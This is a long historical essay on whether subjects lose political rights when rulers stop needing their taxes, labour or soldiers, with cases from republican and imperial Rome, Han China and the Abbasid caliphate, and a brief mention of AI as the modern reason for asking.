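# Historical cases where rulers stopped needing their subjects' labour or soldiers

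## Why rulers might grant rights to people they need

Rulers have usually needed farmers and merchants to pay taxes, young men to serve as soldiers, and clerks, smiths and shipwrights to do skilled work. Many scholars hold that this need helps explain why ordinary people have political rights, meaning a recognised say in government, such as a vote, a seat in an assembly or the power to refuse a tax. Political rights differ from welfare and physical safety, because a ruler can feed and protect people without consulting them.

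The thesis is that people gain political rights when a ruler needs something from them and they can withhold it. Both conditions matter. A planter depended on his slaves' labour but gave them no say, because he could force them to work by whipping them. Leverage is the power people have over a ruler because they can withhold something he wants or otherwise harm his interests.

If rulers granted rights partly because they needed their subjects, those subjects might lose their rights when the need ends. A number of rulers have found another source of money, work or soldiers: Rome relied on its empire, caliphs bought slaves to train as soldiers, kings of Spain had American silver, and the Gulf monarchs have oil. What their subjects lost, and what some kept, is evidence on whether rights last once a ruler no longer needs the people who hold them. AI has revived the question because AI systems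 can do a growing share of paid work, and may come to do the work of soldiers and officials as well. A government with such systems might need its people less than any of these rulers did, since it could replace them in every role at once.

### Taxes

Fiscal bargaining is the exchange in which rulers concede political rights or policies in return for taxes. The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the idea its best-known form. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares the founders of European states to gangsters running a protection racket. These rulers shared power because they needed money for wars, not out of principle. The people who had the money could refuse to pay, underpay or delay, so collecting it year after year took some degree of consent, which rulers had to win through concessions.

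The political scientist Margaret Levi described the same exchange as a ruler's calculation. In her account, a ruler takes as much revenue as he can, given the taxpayers' bargaining strength, the cost of assessing and collecting the tax, and how much he values next year's money against this year's. Collection costs least when taxpayers choose to pay, knowing that the state will come after them if they do not. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance, and a ruler can get more of it by governing in ways that taxpayers accept. She thought English monarchs conceded more than French ones because their bargaining position was weaker.

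Rulers have the most reason to please people with a lot of money that is hard for them to take, so this logic does not favour the poor. In Tilly's history, the merchants of the Italian cities, whose wealth was easy to move or hide, ended up governing. In Russia, the tsars bargained with the landowners, giving them land and power over peasants who were too weak to resist and unable to leave.

An early Roman episode shows how people can gain rights by withholding something their rulers need. In 406 BC, according to the historian Livy, Rome began to levy the *tributum*, a property tax that paid the infantry. Rome had no coinage yet and very little bureaucracy, so rich landowners paid the soldiers of their district from their own estates and then recovered the cost from their neighbours. Some of these landowners were probably plebeians, people outside the few patrician families that had held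 nearly all high offices. In the reconstruction given in *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic* (Tan 2022), plebeian leaders refused to do their part in 401, during a war with the neighbouring city of Veii. No plebeian had held high office since 422, but four of the six commanders for 400 were plebeians, as were five of the six for 399. Plebeians gained regular access to the consulship, the highest office, in 366, and a permanent guarantee of it in 342.

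Livy wrote nearly four centuries after these events and may have had poor information about them, so his details should be treated with some caution. The people who gained were also already rich. But Tan draws a lesson that does not depend on modern ideas about taxation and representation: "people with something to withhold will be likely to extract a price". Their demands vary with the time and place.

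The Independent Media Institute's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026) goes further, presenting the source of a government's revenue as the strongest predictor, across thousands of years, of whether rulers share power or concentrate it. No single case could support that claim, and the extreme cases, which political scientists call rentier states, have drawn the most argument. These states live mainly on income from outside their domestic economy, such as oil revenue, and tax their people little. Fiscal bargaining implies that their people will have less say in government, and statisticians have disagreed for years about whether this is true.

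### Soldiers and skilled workers

Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born sociologist, made a similar argument about armies in his book *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He thought economic power ultimately derives from "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence", as the blog Liberty and Power quotes him in *Stanislav Andreski* (2005). He therefore expected societies to be less unequal when they had a high military participation ratio, the share of the population that serves in the armed forces. A ruler can more easily ignore what peasants want if he can fight with a few thousand horsemen than if he has to arm the peasants.

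*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) offers one explanation of why military service might lead to the vote. It treats conscription as a tax in kind, because the state takes by law labour that it could have hired at a market wage. On this view, citizens accept the draft as legitimate only if they also have the vote. In the United States in the 1860s, foreigners who formally declared their intention to become citizens gained the vote and became liable for the draft.

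Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that elites may share power because they need soldiers to fight hard. A government can conscript men, but forcing them to fight well is much harder, so the elite promises them a share of the country's wealth if they do. Soldiers have reason to doubt that the promise will outlast the war. If the elite cannot make it believable, the remaining way to get them to fight hard is to hand over power by giving them the vote.

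What soldiers get in return for service varies widely. In *Rewarding Sacrifice*, Levy (2012) expects the "exchange rate" between sacrifice and reward to depend on the military participation ratio, but also on the level of outside threat, republican ideas about citizenship, how closely military and civilian organisations resemble each other, and how service shapes identities. He offers these as hypotheses for others to test. He also suggests that in many autocracies soldiers receive direct advantages but no wider social contract results, which would limit the argument that rulers grant rights to people they need. Democracies, too, have often rewarded soldiers with something other than rights. American veterans of the Civil War got pensions, and those of the Second World War got the benefits of the G.I. Bill.

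The need for soldiers also changes with technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of thirteen great powers, found that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons later made them less desirable. Oil can also reduce the need for conscription, because a government with plenty of it may be able to hire soldiers instead.

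It is also hard to force skilled workers to do their best. An overseer can see whether a man is digging, but he cannot easily tell how hard an engineer or a tax official is trying, and if the engineer leaves the country, training another takes years. Willing skilled workers should therefore produce much more than unwilling ones, which gives skilled workers leverage, though they may use it to get higher pay without ever asking for a vote.

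### Being needed and being feared

People can also have leverage because of the harm they can do. A population that pays no tax and does not serve in the army can still riot or march on the capital, and a ruler may grant rights to prevent this.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2000 that European elites extended the franchise because they feared revolution. Handing out money would have been simpler, but they argue that it would have been less convincing, because an elite can stop paying once the danger has passed but cannot easily take back the vote. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the idea on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat at home by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries and found strong support for the idea. This measure helps separate cause from effect, because a country's own reforms are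 unlikely to have caused an uprising next door. However, news of a revolution abroad can also encourage reformers who do not fear one at home.

Need and fear often arrive together, above all in a conscript army, where the ruler needs the men and has also given them guns. Ingesson and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart. If need drives reform, it should come during a war, while conscripts are dying, and it should take the form of votes for men. If fear drives it, the dangerous moment is just after the war, when the troops are no longer busy fighting, and rulers should concede other things too, such as elections where there were none or an end to royal control over who forms the government. (In their own data, conscription makes wider male suffrage more likely only in wartime.)

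If a ruler replaces tax revenue with oil revenue, his subjects can no longer pressure him by withholding taxes, though they can still riot. Hiring foreign soldiers is more serious for his subjects, because the ruler no longer needs them to fight and can also use the foreign soldiers against them.

### A worked example

Suppose a ruler gets 100 a year from willing subjects and 30 from coerced ones. Their consent is then worth up to 70 a year to him, so he gains from any concession that secures it for less than that.

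If the ruler can replace what his subjects supplied with another source of work, soldiers or money that yields 80 on its own, he can have 100 with their consent or 80 without it. Their consent is then worth only 20 to him, so some concessions that made sense before no longer do.

A windfall is income that comes on top of what subjects supply. If the 80 is a windfall, the ruler has 180 with consent and 110 without. He still gets 70 more with consent, as he did before the windfall, so on these numbers he has no new reason to take away anyone's rights.

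That holds only if an extra coin is worth as much to a rich ruler as to a poor one. If he instead values money by its square root, each extra coin matters less to him than the one before.

| | Income with consent | Income without | Gain from consent | Gain if he values money by its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects alone | 100 | 30 | 70 | 4.5 |
| Replacement yielding 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.1 |
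| Windfall of 80 | 180 | 110 | 70 | 2.9 |

Suppose he dislikes sharing power enough to take 4 points off his total on the square-root scale. Before the windfall he shares power, because what he gains by it is worth 4.5 points. Afterwards he refuses, although his subjects can offer him as much as before, because he is now so rich that their offer is worth less than 4 points to him.

The same calculation can include the ruler's fear of revolt. Counting in money again, if the ruler has the replacement but subjects without rights have a one in four chance of a revolt that would cost him his whole 80, refusing them rights is worth 60 on average. Their consent is then worth 40, twice as much as before, provided that rights would prevent a revolt.

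In practice, income is harder to classify. A ruler may at first add oil money to his tax revenue and later stop collecting taxes, so that the oil money replaces them. Or he may spend the oil money on police, which lets him take more by force.

### Doubts about the thesis

England is the standard example of fiscal bargaining, but Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that scholars have it backwards and that representation there began as a duty. The king ordered towns and counties to send men to Parliament with full powers to bind their communities to whatever it decided. The communities bore the cost, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Great lords attended because they held land from the Crown, and no noble had a right to attend until the seventeenth century.

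A weak king could not have enforced any of this. In France, local groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes and resist the king's demands, and representation never became the way the whole country was run. Boucoyannis argues that a strong state came first, then effective taxation, and only then demands for rights from people who were already paying taxes.

She is writing about how parliaments began, and she allows that bargaining may well matter later, when people fight over whether an existing institution survives or whom it includes. That later stage is the relevant one when rulers come to need their subjects less, because rulers can only take away rights that people already have. In her account, nobles who paid tax had a reason to support the assembly that set it, and assemblies withered where nobles paid none. So an assembly may be in danger as soon as the powerful stop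 paying tax, whatever happens to everyone else.

Another difficulty is that the same need can have opposite results. Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, model a contest in which the state and society each invest in their own strength. When the two are well matched, each has to keep up with the other and both grow strong, as in Switzerland. When the state is far ahead, as in Prussia, society stops competing, and the state then invests less too because it has no rival. A threat of war can push a country towards either outcome, depending on where it starts, so a ruler's need for men and money does not determine what his subjects will get in return. By extension, the model suggests that subjects who lose leverage could go on to lose more, because people who have fallen far behind the state have little reason to keep organising.

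### What to ask of each case

Given these doubts, a story in which a ruler found silver and the assembly then disappeared proves little until one knows the following:

1. What did the ruler stop needing? Money, work and soldiers can go separately, and people who lose one kind of leverage may keep another.
2. Who had been supplying it? Often it was a small and wealthy group.
3. What took its place, and did it act as a replacement or as a windfall?
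4. Who lost which rights, who kept theirs, and how long did it take?
5. What else changed at the time? Conquest, civil war or a new religion could have done the same damage without any help from the treasury.

Rome, the caliphate, the Gulf monarchies and the other cases are listed together because rulers in each came to depend less on their subjects. The list can show that subjects sometimes lost rights and sometimes kept them, and it may show how. But even full answers about these cases would not show how often rulers who still needed their subjects took away their rights anyway. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the loss of rights was due to falling dependence. The list probably also overrepresents dramatic cases, since fewer historians will have written about a king who came into money and left his parliament alone.

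## Rome after its citizens stopped paying for its wars

In 167 BC the Roman Senate stopped levying the *tributum*, the property tax that had paid the infantry for more than two centuries. Rome had just conquered Macedon, and plunder and payments from overseas now covered the cost of its wars. In the generations that followed, landowners bought slaves to do farm work that free men might have done, and emperors eventually filled the legions with men from outside Italy. In AD 14 Roman citizens stopped electing their magistrates, the officials who governed the state and led its armies. The general course of events fits the thesis that people lose rights when rulers stop needing them, but the dates fit it less well.

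Roman citizens had political rights to lose. Adult male citizens met in assemblies to elect magistrates, pass laws and vote on war and peace. The Senate, a council made up largely of former magistrates, could not bind the assemblies, but ACOUP's *How to Roman Republic 101* (2023) notes that they usually voted as the Senate recommended.

Wealth counted heavily in the assembly that chose the consuls. Citizens voted in 193 groups sorted by property, and each group had one vote. Until a reform in the third century BC, the cavalry and the richest class held 98 of the 193 votes, a majority, according to *Geography and the Reform of the Comitia Centuriata*. If they agreed, the voting ended before poorer citizens voted. Citizens without land, perhaps one in seven, shared a single group.

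### A tax that neighbours collected

Every five years two elected censors recorded what each head of household owned. When Rome went to war, as it did almost every year, landowners who were not serving paid a small percentage of their declared property. Tan cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.46 per cent, so a man with property worth 10,000 coins would have paid between 20 and 46 coins. Even a rich Roman paid no more than about a third of what a family of five spent on wheat in a year, though these calculations have enormous margins of error. The state could spend this money only on infantry pay. If a war made a profit, the state was supposed to refund the tax, but it rarely did.

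Rich landowners called *tribuni aerarii* collected the tax and paid the soldiers. They were unpaid themselves, and a soldier could legally seize the property of one who failed to pay him. Tan thinks reputation kept them honest, because a collector also lent to, hired and traded with the people he taxed. No surviving source describes a collection, so this is a reconstruction. Tan suggests in *The Long Shadow of Tributum in the Long Fourth Century* (2023) that military pay and the tax together probably involved more people than any other civic institution at Rome.

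Conquest did not usually pay for itself. Rosenstein, in *Bellum se ipsum alet?* ("Will war feed itself?"), argues that most wars of the early second century BC ran at a loss, with a few rich victories as exceptions. After Rome defeated Hannibal, Carthage had to pay it a huge sum, 10,000 talents of silver, but this barely covered a third of the legions' pay for the war (Gauthier 2015, *Financing War in the Roman Republic*). Roman taxpayers therefore funded much of the conquest of the empire whose revenue later replaced their taxes.

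Rome may have had reasons besides money for ending the tax. Tan points out that a system run by local landowners suited wars near home, but by the second century Roman armies were fighting for years at a time from Portugal to Turkey. The collectors, who were among the people with the most leverage, may also have been glad to stop collecting and give that leverage up, since Macedonian mines and Spanish olive groves offered better returns than chasing neighbours for small debts.

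### Who lost bargaining power

The tax fell mainly on the *assidui*, moderately prosperous citizens who owned enough property to owe both tax and infantry service. Rosenstein argues that the Republic's dependence on them gave them substantial power, and that its leaders worked to keep this class strong. The rate was low, but the Senate had no other revenue as large, so a widespread refusal would have crippled a campaign. Once the tax ended, he argues, power began to shift from the *assidui* to the Senate.

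Tan made a stronger claim in his doctoral thesis, *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History* (2011), where he called untaxed citizens "effectively disenfranchised". They could still vote, but he argued that they could no longer stop aristocrats from enriching themselves at the state's expense. A few men became so rich that public institutions could not match their resources. Poorer citizens attached themselves to these patrons instead of relying on the state, and the state eventually fell in its competition with them. His later book, *Power and public finance at Rome, 264-49 BCE*, argues that citizens quickly lost their bargaining power once taxation at home ended.

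By 2022 Tan was giving more weight to the men who had collected the tax. Collecting it had given them power over their neighbours and public honour in a society that cared a great deal about rank. About thirty years after the tax ended, equestrians, rich citizens who did not hold political office, began to demand control of the juries in certain trials, including some trials of senators. Historians have usually explained this by the equestrians' business interests. Tan thinks they also wanted a public role to replace the one they had lost. Their quarrel with the Senate lasted until the first emperor, Augustus, created new offices for them.

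In the earlier account, ordinary taxpayers could no longer restrain the nobles after the tax ended, whereas in the later one, the Republic lost the cooperation of rich men outside the Senate, which divided the elite. Tan's main evidence for the later account is that elite politics began to settle down thirty to forty years after the tax began and became turbulent again thirty to forty years after it ended. This is weak evidence, particularly since conquest was changing so much else.

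### Reforms that came after the tax ended

Roman citizens' voting rights grew stronger after the state stopped taxing them in 167 BC, because they gained the secret ballot. This is evidence against the view that they lost their leverage that year, since they should then have won less from the Senate. Romans had voted by speaking their choice aloud, which let a patron or creditor hear it. A law of 139 BC introduced written ballots for elections, and further laws extended them to most trials before the people in 137, to legislation in 131 and to treason trials in 107.

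Citizens also won land and cheap food. In 133 BC Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune (an official elected by the common people to protect their interests), passed a law to reclaim public land from people who held more than the legal limit and give it to poorer citizens in small plots. Senators and their followers killed him and many of his supporters that year. His brother Gaius began the sale of subsidised grain in 123 and died in another round of killing in 121. The subsidy continued after his death, and in 58 BC the grain became free.

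Land and grain are welfare rather than political rights, but citizens obtained them by voting, so their votes must still have mattered. One explanation is that each noble needed votes to beat the others to high office, although the nobles as a group no longer needed the citizens' taxes. Fear of riots by a hungry crowd in the capital probably played a part too.

Revenue from the empire meant the Senate no longer depended on taxpayers, but it also gave tribunes something to distribute to win votes. When the last king of Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, left his kingdom to Rome in 133 BC, the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed using the inheritance for his land reform.

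The killings fit Tan's thesis better. He suggests that the ruling class could take a harder line with the Gracchi because it no longer depended on citizens' taxes. The vote benefited citizens unevenly because they had to cast it in person at Rome. Scholars put turnout in the late Republic at no more than about 10 per cent, according to *Elections in the Roman Republic*. A farmer who lived several days' journey away may have gained little from the ballot or the grain.

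### Slaves on the land

Roman victories also produced captives, and dealers sold many of them to the owners of large estates in Italy. No count of them survives. Scheidel (2010), in *Human Mobility in Roman Italy, II*, estimates from the bottom up that Italy never had more than 1.5 million slaves, while earlier historians had suggested two or three million. He thinks it took between two and four million arrivals over the last two centuries BC to create that population. The range is wide because historians have to assume how many slaves were women, how many had children and how soon they died.

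In the traditional account, long wars kept peasants away from their farms until the farms failed, and rich men bought the land and worked it with slaves. That account also holds that Rome then ran short of citizens with enough property to serve in the legions. Gauthier and others have challenged much of this. Rosenstein argued in an earlier book that the army mostly took labour that family farms did not need, and that plunder could leave a family better off. A growing free population may also have divided the land into plots too small to live on.

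It is therefore uncertain how many citizens lost work or land to slaves. These citizens lost leverage over landowners, but the state had never relied on hired farm labour as it relied on taxes and soldiers. They lost political power less directly, because a man who sold his farm fell into a lower property class. Without any change in the law, his vote could then count for almost nothing in the assembly that elected consuls.

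### Soldiers who looked to their generals

Rome went on needing its citizens as soldiers long after it stopped taxing them. Brunt (1974), in *Conscription and Volunteering in the Roman Imperial Army*, writes that conscription was usual and hated in late republican Italy, above all between 49 and 29 BC. In many years of the first century BC, the state called up tens of thousands of Italians. If being needed by the state were enough to protect people's rights, these men should have been able to defend the Republic's assemblies.

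Rome's Italian allies supplied about half of a typical army at their own communities' expense, but they had no vote at Rome. Many of them revolted in the Social War of 90 to 88 BC, and Rome granted the Italians citizenship. Rome needed these men as soldiers and also had reason to fear them, so it is unclear how much each motive mattered. Still, people could win the franchise by force of arms two generations after the war tax on citizens ended.

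Gauthier argues that this settlement at least doubled the cost of an army, because Rome now had to pay the Italians as citizen soldiers. The Senate let generals raise more of the money themselves, from their own fortunes or from the regions where they fought. Soldiers then looked to their commander for plunder, cash gifts and land when they retired. They still had leverage, but they used it to get rewards from generals, who used the soldiers' loyalty against political rivals.

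In 88 BC, an assembly of Roman citizens voted to transfer command of a lucrative eastern war from the consul Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla's soldiers, who were also citizens, expected to profit from the campaign. They followed him to Rome, seized the city and helped him overturn the vote.

Older histories often blame Marius for creating such armies, because he enlisted volunteers without property in 107 BC. Gauthier thinks the civil wars did far more than Marius to turn a citizen militia into a standing army, and that Augustus completed the change. He also thinks the return of what was effectively private warfare contributed to the end of the Republic. The historian Erich Gruen had already gone further in 1974, arguing that civil war brought down a Republic whose institutions were still working. If Gruen is right, the Republic did not go through a long decline that the end of the tax could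 explain.

Other historians emphasise rivalry among the nobles. The Republic had tried to stop any one of them from becoming more powerful than the rest by limiting terms of office to a year, making magistrates share power and giving the Senate control of public money. Overseas wars gave a few commanders enough time in command, wealth and loyal troops to escape these limits. Tan's earlier account includes this rivalry but adds that nobles could enrich themselves so freely because taxpayers had lost the power to stop them.

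Scipio Africanus, who defeated Hannibal, is a partial comparison. He held command for most of a decade and captured rich Spanish silver mines while Roman citizens were still paying the war tax, but his rivals hounded him into retirement. This suggests that the Republic could restrain a great commander before 167 BC. However, other nobles restrained him, so his case does not show that the Republic's dependence on taxpayers was the reason.

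The tax returned in 43 BC, when civil war had emptied the treasury. The orator Cicero, who supported it, complained that rich men were making shameless declarations of what they owned. Later that year Mark Antony, Octavian (the future Augustus) and Lepidus took control of the state, and they enforced payment by threatening to confiscate property. When they tried to tax 1,400 rich women, a woman named Hortensia led a protest in the Forum, and the ancient historian Appian gives her a speech asking why women should pay when they had no share in government. The crowd's support for the women led the three men to reduce the number to 400. But nobody regained a say in government by being taxed again, because the new rulers had armies and could take the money by force.

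### Italians leave the legions

Augustus turned the legions into a permanent force. In the late Republic a soldier had some claim to discharge after six years, but under Augustus soldiers came to serve 25 years or more, often in distant provinces. He still conscripted Italians at times, especially in the emergencies of AD 6 and AD 9. His successor Tiberius preferred to conscript men in the provinces.

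Brunt summarises counts of legionaries whose origins are known, mostly from inscriptions:

| Period | From Italy | From the provinces | Italian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus to Caligula (to AD 41) | 207 | 128 | 62% |
| Claudius and Nero (41–68) | 117 | 123 | 49% |
| Vespasian to Trajan (69–117) | 73 | 268 | 21% |
| Hadrian to about 300 | 17 | 1,866 | 1% |

Adams's *Origins of Roman Equestrian Officials* gives 65 per cent for the earliest period, although its counts work out at 62. Either figure may be too high, since few inscriptions survive from the eastern legions, which recruited mainly in the provinces. By contrast, more than half of the second-century soldiers in Adams's table are known from African inscriptions. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but Brunt considers the decline beyond doubt.

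He thinks emperors avoided conscription in Italy because it would be unpopular, and few men there would volunteer for 25 years on a distant frontier. He rejects the idea that emperors excluded Italians out of fear. The change was probably a relief to Italians, as the end of the tax may have been to their ancestors. Emperors could still conscript Italians in a crisis, and Marcus Aurelius raised two new legions in Italy in the 160s.

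Provincials received Roman citizenship in return for joining the legions, as the thesis would predict. But by then citizenship no longer gave them a real say in choosing Rome's government.

### The end of elections in AD 14

Augustus kept holding elections, though historians disagree about how free they were. A law of AD 5 gave selected groups of senators and equestrians an early vote on candidates for the highest offices. After Augustus died in AD 14, Tiberius moved the choice of magistrates from the assemblies to the Senate. The historian Tacitus, in a translation reproduced by Classical Wisdom, writes that until then the emperor had decided the most important elections, but voters had settled some of the others. He adds that the people only grumbled about the change, and that senators were glad not to have to pay bribes to voters any more.

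This happened 180 years after the Senate suspended the tax, too long a gap for lost tax revenue to be a sufficient explanation. The emperor also still needed Italian soldiers, since Italians made up most of the known legionaries. The more immediate change was that one man now controlled the armies and the highest appointments. Nobles had courted voters because elections decided who would govern and command, but under an emperor they had to please him instead.

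Soldiers still had leverage in AD 14, when legions on the Rhine and the Danube mutinied for better pay and shorter service. They did not ask for the elections back. Long-serving men on a frontier could not have voted at Rome anyway, and an emperor could satisfy them with money and discharges.

An assembly continued to meet for some time to confirm lists of magistrates, and Caligula briefly restored popular elections. Elections in the towns lasted well into the second century. The emperor had few officials and relied on town councils to collect taxes and keep order, while local candidates often paid for games and public buildings. Painted election notices still covered the walls of Pompeii when Vesuvius buried it in AD 79, 65 years after voters at Rome had lost their choice of magistrates.

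## Han China and the Abbasid caliphate: outsiders replace subjects as soldiers

Rome stopped taxing its citizens for war in 167 BC but went on conscripting them for more than a century. The emperors of Han China (202 BC to AD 220), by contrast, gave up training peasants as soldiers but continued to tax them. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, replaced many of their Arab and Iranian troops in the ninth century with Turks from Central Asia, whom they often bought as slaves. In both the Han and Abbasid empires, the new soldiers had few ties to the population, and armies of this kind eventually deposed the rulers who paid them.

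These cases show more about leverage than about political rights, because neither empire had elections or a national assembly to abolish. People mostly stood to lose land, pay, rank or influence.

### What Chinese peasants received for fighting

Aristocrats did most of the fighting in early China. In *Chinese Culture and the Chinese Military*, the historian Lei Haizong reconstructs the seventh-century BC army of Qi, a state in what is now Shandong. Around the capital, 30,000 households of hereditary warriors each sent one man. He estimates that in the countryside, where most people lived, about one household in forty-five supplied a man for the chariot teams.

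In the Warring States period (453 to 221 BC), a handful of large states fought one another for survival, and their rulers put most peasants into the army. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui thinks Tilly's account of European rulers bargaining for the means of war fits this period well. In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, she writes that rulers had to persuade men to fight and die, so they made three concessions. Peasants received land in return for military service, taxes and labour. Several states published legal codes meant to bind rulers as well as subjects. Scholars could speak freely because those who offended one ruler could offer their advice to another.

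Soldiers could also win rank. Qin, the state that had conquered all the others by 221 BC, had twenty ranks for military merit, and a commoner who rose high enough could claim the same ceremonial respect as a district magistrate.

Hui calls these gains citizenship rights, meaning enforceable claims on the state that people had won by bargaining over war. They were not political rights in the narrower sense, since no peasant voted, consented to a tax or sat in an assembly. The philosopher Mencius taught that Heaven judged a ruler through the eyes of the people and that killing a tyrant was not regicide, but the people could act on this only by revolting.

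Li Zhi'an (李治安, 2018) calls this arrangement state serfdom in *秦汉以降编民耕战政策模式初探*, a study of how Chinese states used registered peasants for farming and war. In his view, rulers handed out land and registered households so that officials could control everyone without aristocrats in between. On this reading, the land was more a way to keep peasants where the state could tax and conscript them than a concession.

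Qin's rule after 221 BC supports Li's darker reading, at least once a single state had won. The new empire still needed huge numbers of peasants as soldiers for campaigns on its northern and southern frontiers, but this did not protect them. Scholars and peasants no longer had a rival state to which they could take their services, and the empire responded to its need for men with heavier conscription, heavier taxes and harsher punishments. Rebellions destroyed the dynasty by 206 BC.

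### Why the Han stopped training peasants

The Han dynasty kept conscription at first. *The army* (2010), a chapter on Han military institutions, explains that all able-bodied men became liable for service at 23. They trained for a year in their home region as infantrymen, cavalrymen or sailors, then served for a year as guards in the capital or at a regional king's court, or in a garrison.

The website Weapons and Warfare describes how this system ended, in an account apparently taken from *The Early Chinese Empires* by the historian Mark Edward Lewis. After the emperor defeated a revolt by regional kings in 154 BC, large wars inside China became unlikely. The main enemy was now the Xiongnu, a confederacy of nomads on the northern border. A peasant serving for one year could not master riding or the crossbow, and he went home too soon to be much use in a distant garrison. Emperor Wu, who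 reigned from 140 to 87 BC, let some peasants pay a tax instead of serving and spent the money on professional soldiers. He also recruited nomads who were enemies of the Xiongnu, and the government sent some convicts to guard the frontier.

The professionals replaced peasants as soldiers, but the court still needed peasants' taxes to pay for them. Peasants could in principle have withheld those taxes, but a farmer had little chance of hiding a crop that stood in a registered field, and farmers had no organisation through which to refuse together.

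The government turned this gradual change into a policy because it feared the peasants. In AD 23, rebels killed Wang Mang, an official who had taken the throne in AD 9. The rebellion showed that conscripts could turn against the government, especially in autumn, when each region's adult men gathered for inspection and training. It also showed that many peasants would follow powerful local families rather than officials. Guangwu, the emperor who restored the dynasty, was also short of money because the fighting had displaced so many taxpayers. His government abolished the annual training and the local military officials, and kept a small professional army near the capital. An online history by Vandenbroeck dates the formal abolition of universal service to AD 31.

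Military training had made Han peasants dangerous, which gave them leverage, and the government deliberately took that leverage away. Roman emperors probably had a different reason for recruiting fewer Italians, since Brunt found no sign that the emperors feared them.

"Abolition" may be too strong. *The army* states that the Later Han, as historians call the restored dynasty, also had conscription. In *後漢の軍事組織に関する一考察*, a study of the Later Han's armed forces, Kobayashi (小林, 1991) describes a reduction in local standing troops and examines the camps that replaced them. He warns that little evidence survives and that historians have not agreed on how service worked even under the earlier Han. The government may have stopped training peasants without giving up its right to call them up.

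The shift towards outsiders is clearer. After the Xiongnu split in AD 48, the Han settled large numbers of nomads inside the empire in their own tribal groups. Tens of thousands of professional soldiers watched them from permanent frontier camps. The court also paid the Xianbei, another nomadic people, 270 million coins a year to kill Xiongnu and control a third group. Lewis finds more than fifty recorded cases of non-Chinese soldiers in the empire's armies, and in 27 of them the histories mention no Chinese troops. Some of these soldiers put down rebellions inside China, a task for which peasant conscripts had proved unreliable.

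### Peasants, landowners and the frontier armies

Many peasants were probably glad to escape two years of service. Lei, who wrote in the 1930s, nonetheless thought the change was a disaster, because he believed that people who could not or would not fight for the state stopped feeling responsible for it. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the English translation, he blamed two thousand years of Chinese stagnation on the loss of "genuine military citizenship". Lei also accused ancient governments of disarming people so that they could not challenge authority.

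Lei's argument has serious weaknesses. The reviewer, Ching Wah Chin, points out that later dynasties fought and expanded a great deal, and that he drew sweeping conclusions from scattered evidence. Lei was also writing during Japan's attack on China and wanted his readers to recover a martial spirit.

Later Chinese history also counts against the idea that military service brings political rights. Li traces several revivals of the old system. Dynasties from the fifth century to the eighth again gave peasants land and used some of them as militia, and the Ming dynasty (1368 to 1644) assigned households fixed duties to the state. Peasants became useful as soldiers again without gaining a vote or an assembly.

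Great landowners did better than peasants under the Later Han. The court still needed someone to keep order in the countryside, and it gave its magistrates so little money and staff that they depended on local notables. Hui attributes this to the size of the unified empire and its lack of rival states, rather than to the end of conscription. Powerful families also already had the loyalty of many peasants before Guangwu's reforms, which were partly a response to that loyalty. But conscription had been one of the few ways the state commanded peasants directly, so ending it probably helped the landowners.

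The change hurt the dynasty when it needed soldiers quickly. In 184 a religious movement called the Yellow Turbans rebelled across several provinces, and the court had to let governors and local strongmen raise troops. Five years later Dong Zhuo, a frontier general whose army included many nomads, marched into the capital, deposed the emperor and replaced him with his younger brother. Rival warlords then divided the country, and the last Han emperor abdicated in 220.

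Dong Zhuo's coup came more than 150 years after military training for peasants ended, and palace feuds had badly weakened the court in the meantime. The choice of soldiers still helps to explain why the coup came from the frontier. Lewis also blames the resettlement of nomads for a later breakdown of order in the north-west, which drove large numbers of Chinese south.

By the fourth century, rulers in northern China were desperate for conscripts and taxes again. War had meanwhile driven peasants into the strongholds of aristocrats, according to *Leviathan's Offer* (2021), which draws on the careers of 2,590 members of the elite. The peasants became the aristocrats' clients and serfs in return for food and safety, and the aristocrats sheltered them from the state. Because the state needed peasants again, the aristocrats who controlled them gained leverage, much as Russian landowners had leverage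 with the tsars.

The Tang dynasty (618 to 907) repeated the Han's mistake of stationing permanent armies on distant frontiers, where the troops became loyal to their commanders. One commander, An Lushan, rebelled in 755, and the dynasty never regained full control of its generals.

### Al-Mu'tasim's Turkish army

The first caliphs conquered the Middle East with armies of Arab tribesmen, who were registered for regular pay. Their descendants came to regard this pay as a right. The Abbasid family seized the caliphate in 750 with an army of Arabs and Iranians from Khurasan, a region covering north-eastern Iran and part of Central Asia. Many of these soldiers settled in Baghdad, and they too expected money and influence for themselves and their sons.

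A caliph who depended on such men had to consider whom they wanted as his successor. In 811 two sons of the caliph Harun al-Rashid went to war over the throne, each backed by part of the army. The winner, al-Ma'mun, owed his victory to commanders from Khurasan and let one of their families, the Tahirids, govern that region almost independently.

Al-Ma'mun's younger brother, al-Mu'tasim, began buying Turkish soldiers while still a prince and had several thousand by the time he became caliph in 833. Turks were excellent mounted archers, but their isolation may have mattered just as much. A Turk newly arrived in Iraq depended entirely on the man who fed and paid him, while a Khurasani officer had relatives, land and a choice of princes to support.

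In 838 several officers from the older army plotted to replace the new caliph with al-Ma'mun's son. The caliph had the leaders killed and relied more heavily on the Turks afterwards. He had already ordered the governor of Egypt to strike Arabs from the military register and stop paying them. Some of the Arabs revolted and lost.

In Baghdad the Turks galloped through crowded streets and knocked people down, and residents killed some of them in revenge. In 836 al-Mu'tasim moved his court and army to Samarra, a new city about 125 kilometres to the north. According to the geographer al-Ya'qubi, he housed the Turks apart from everyone else and bought slave women for them to marry, so that they would not form ties with local families.

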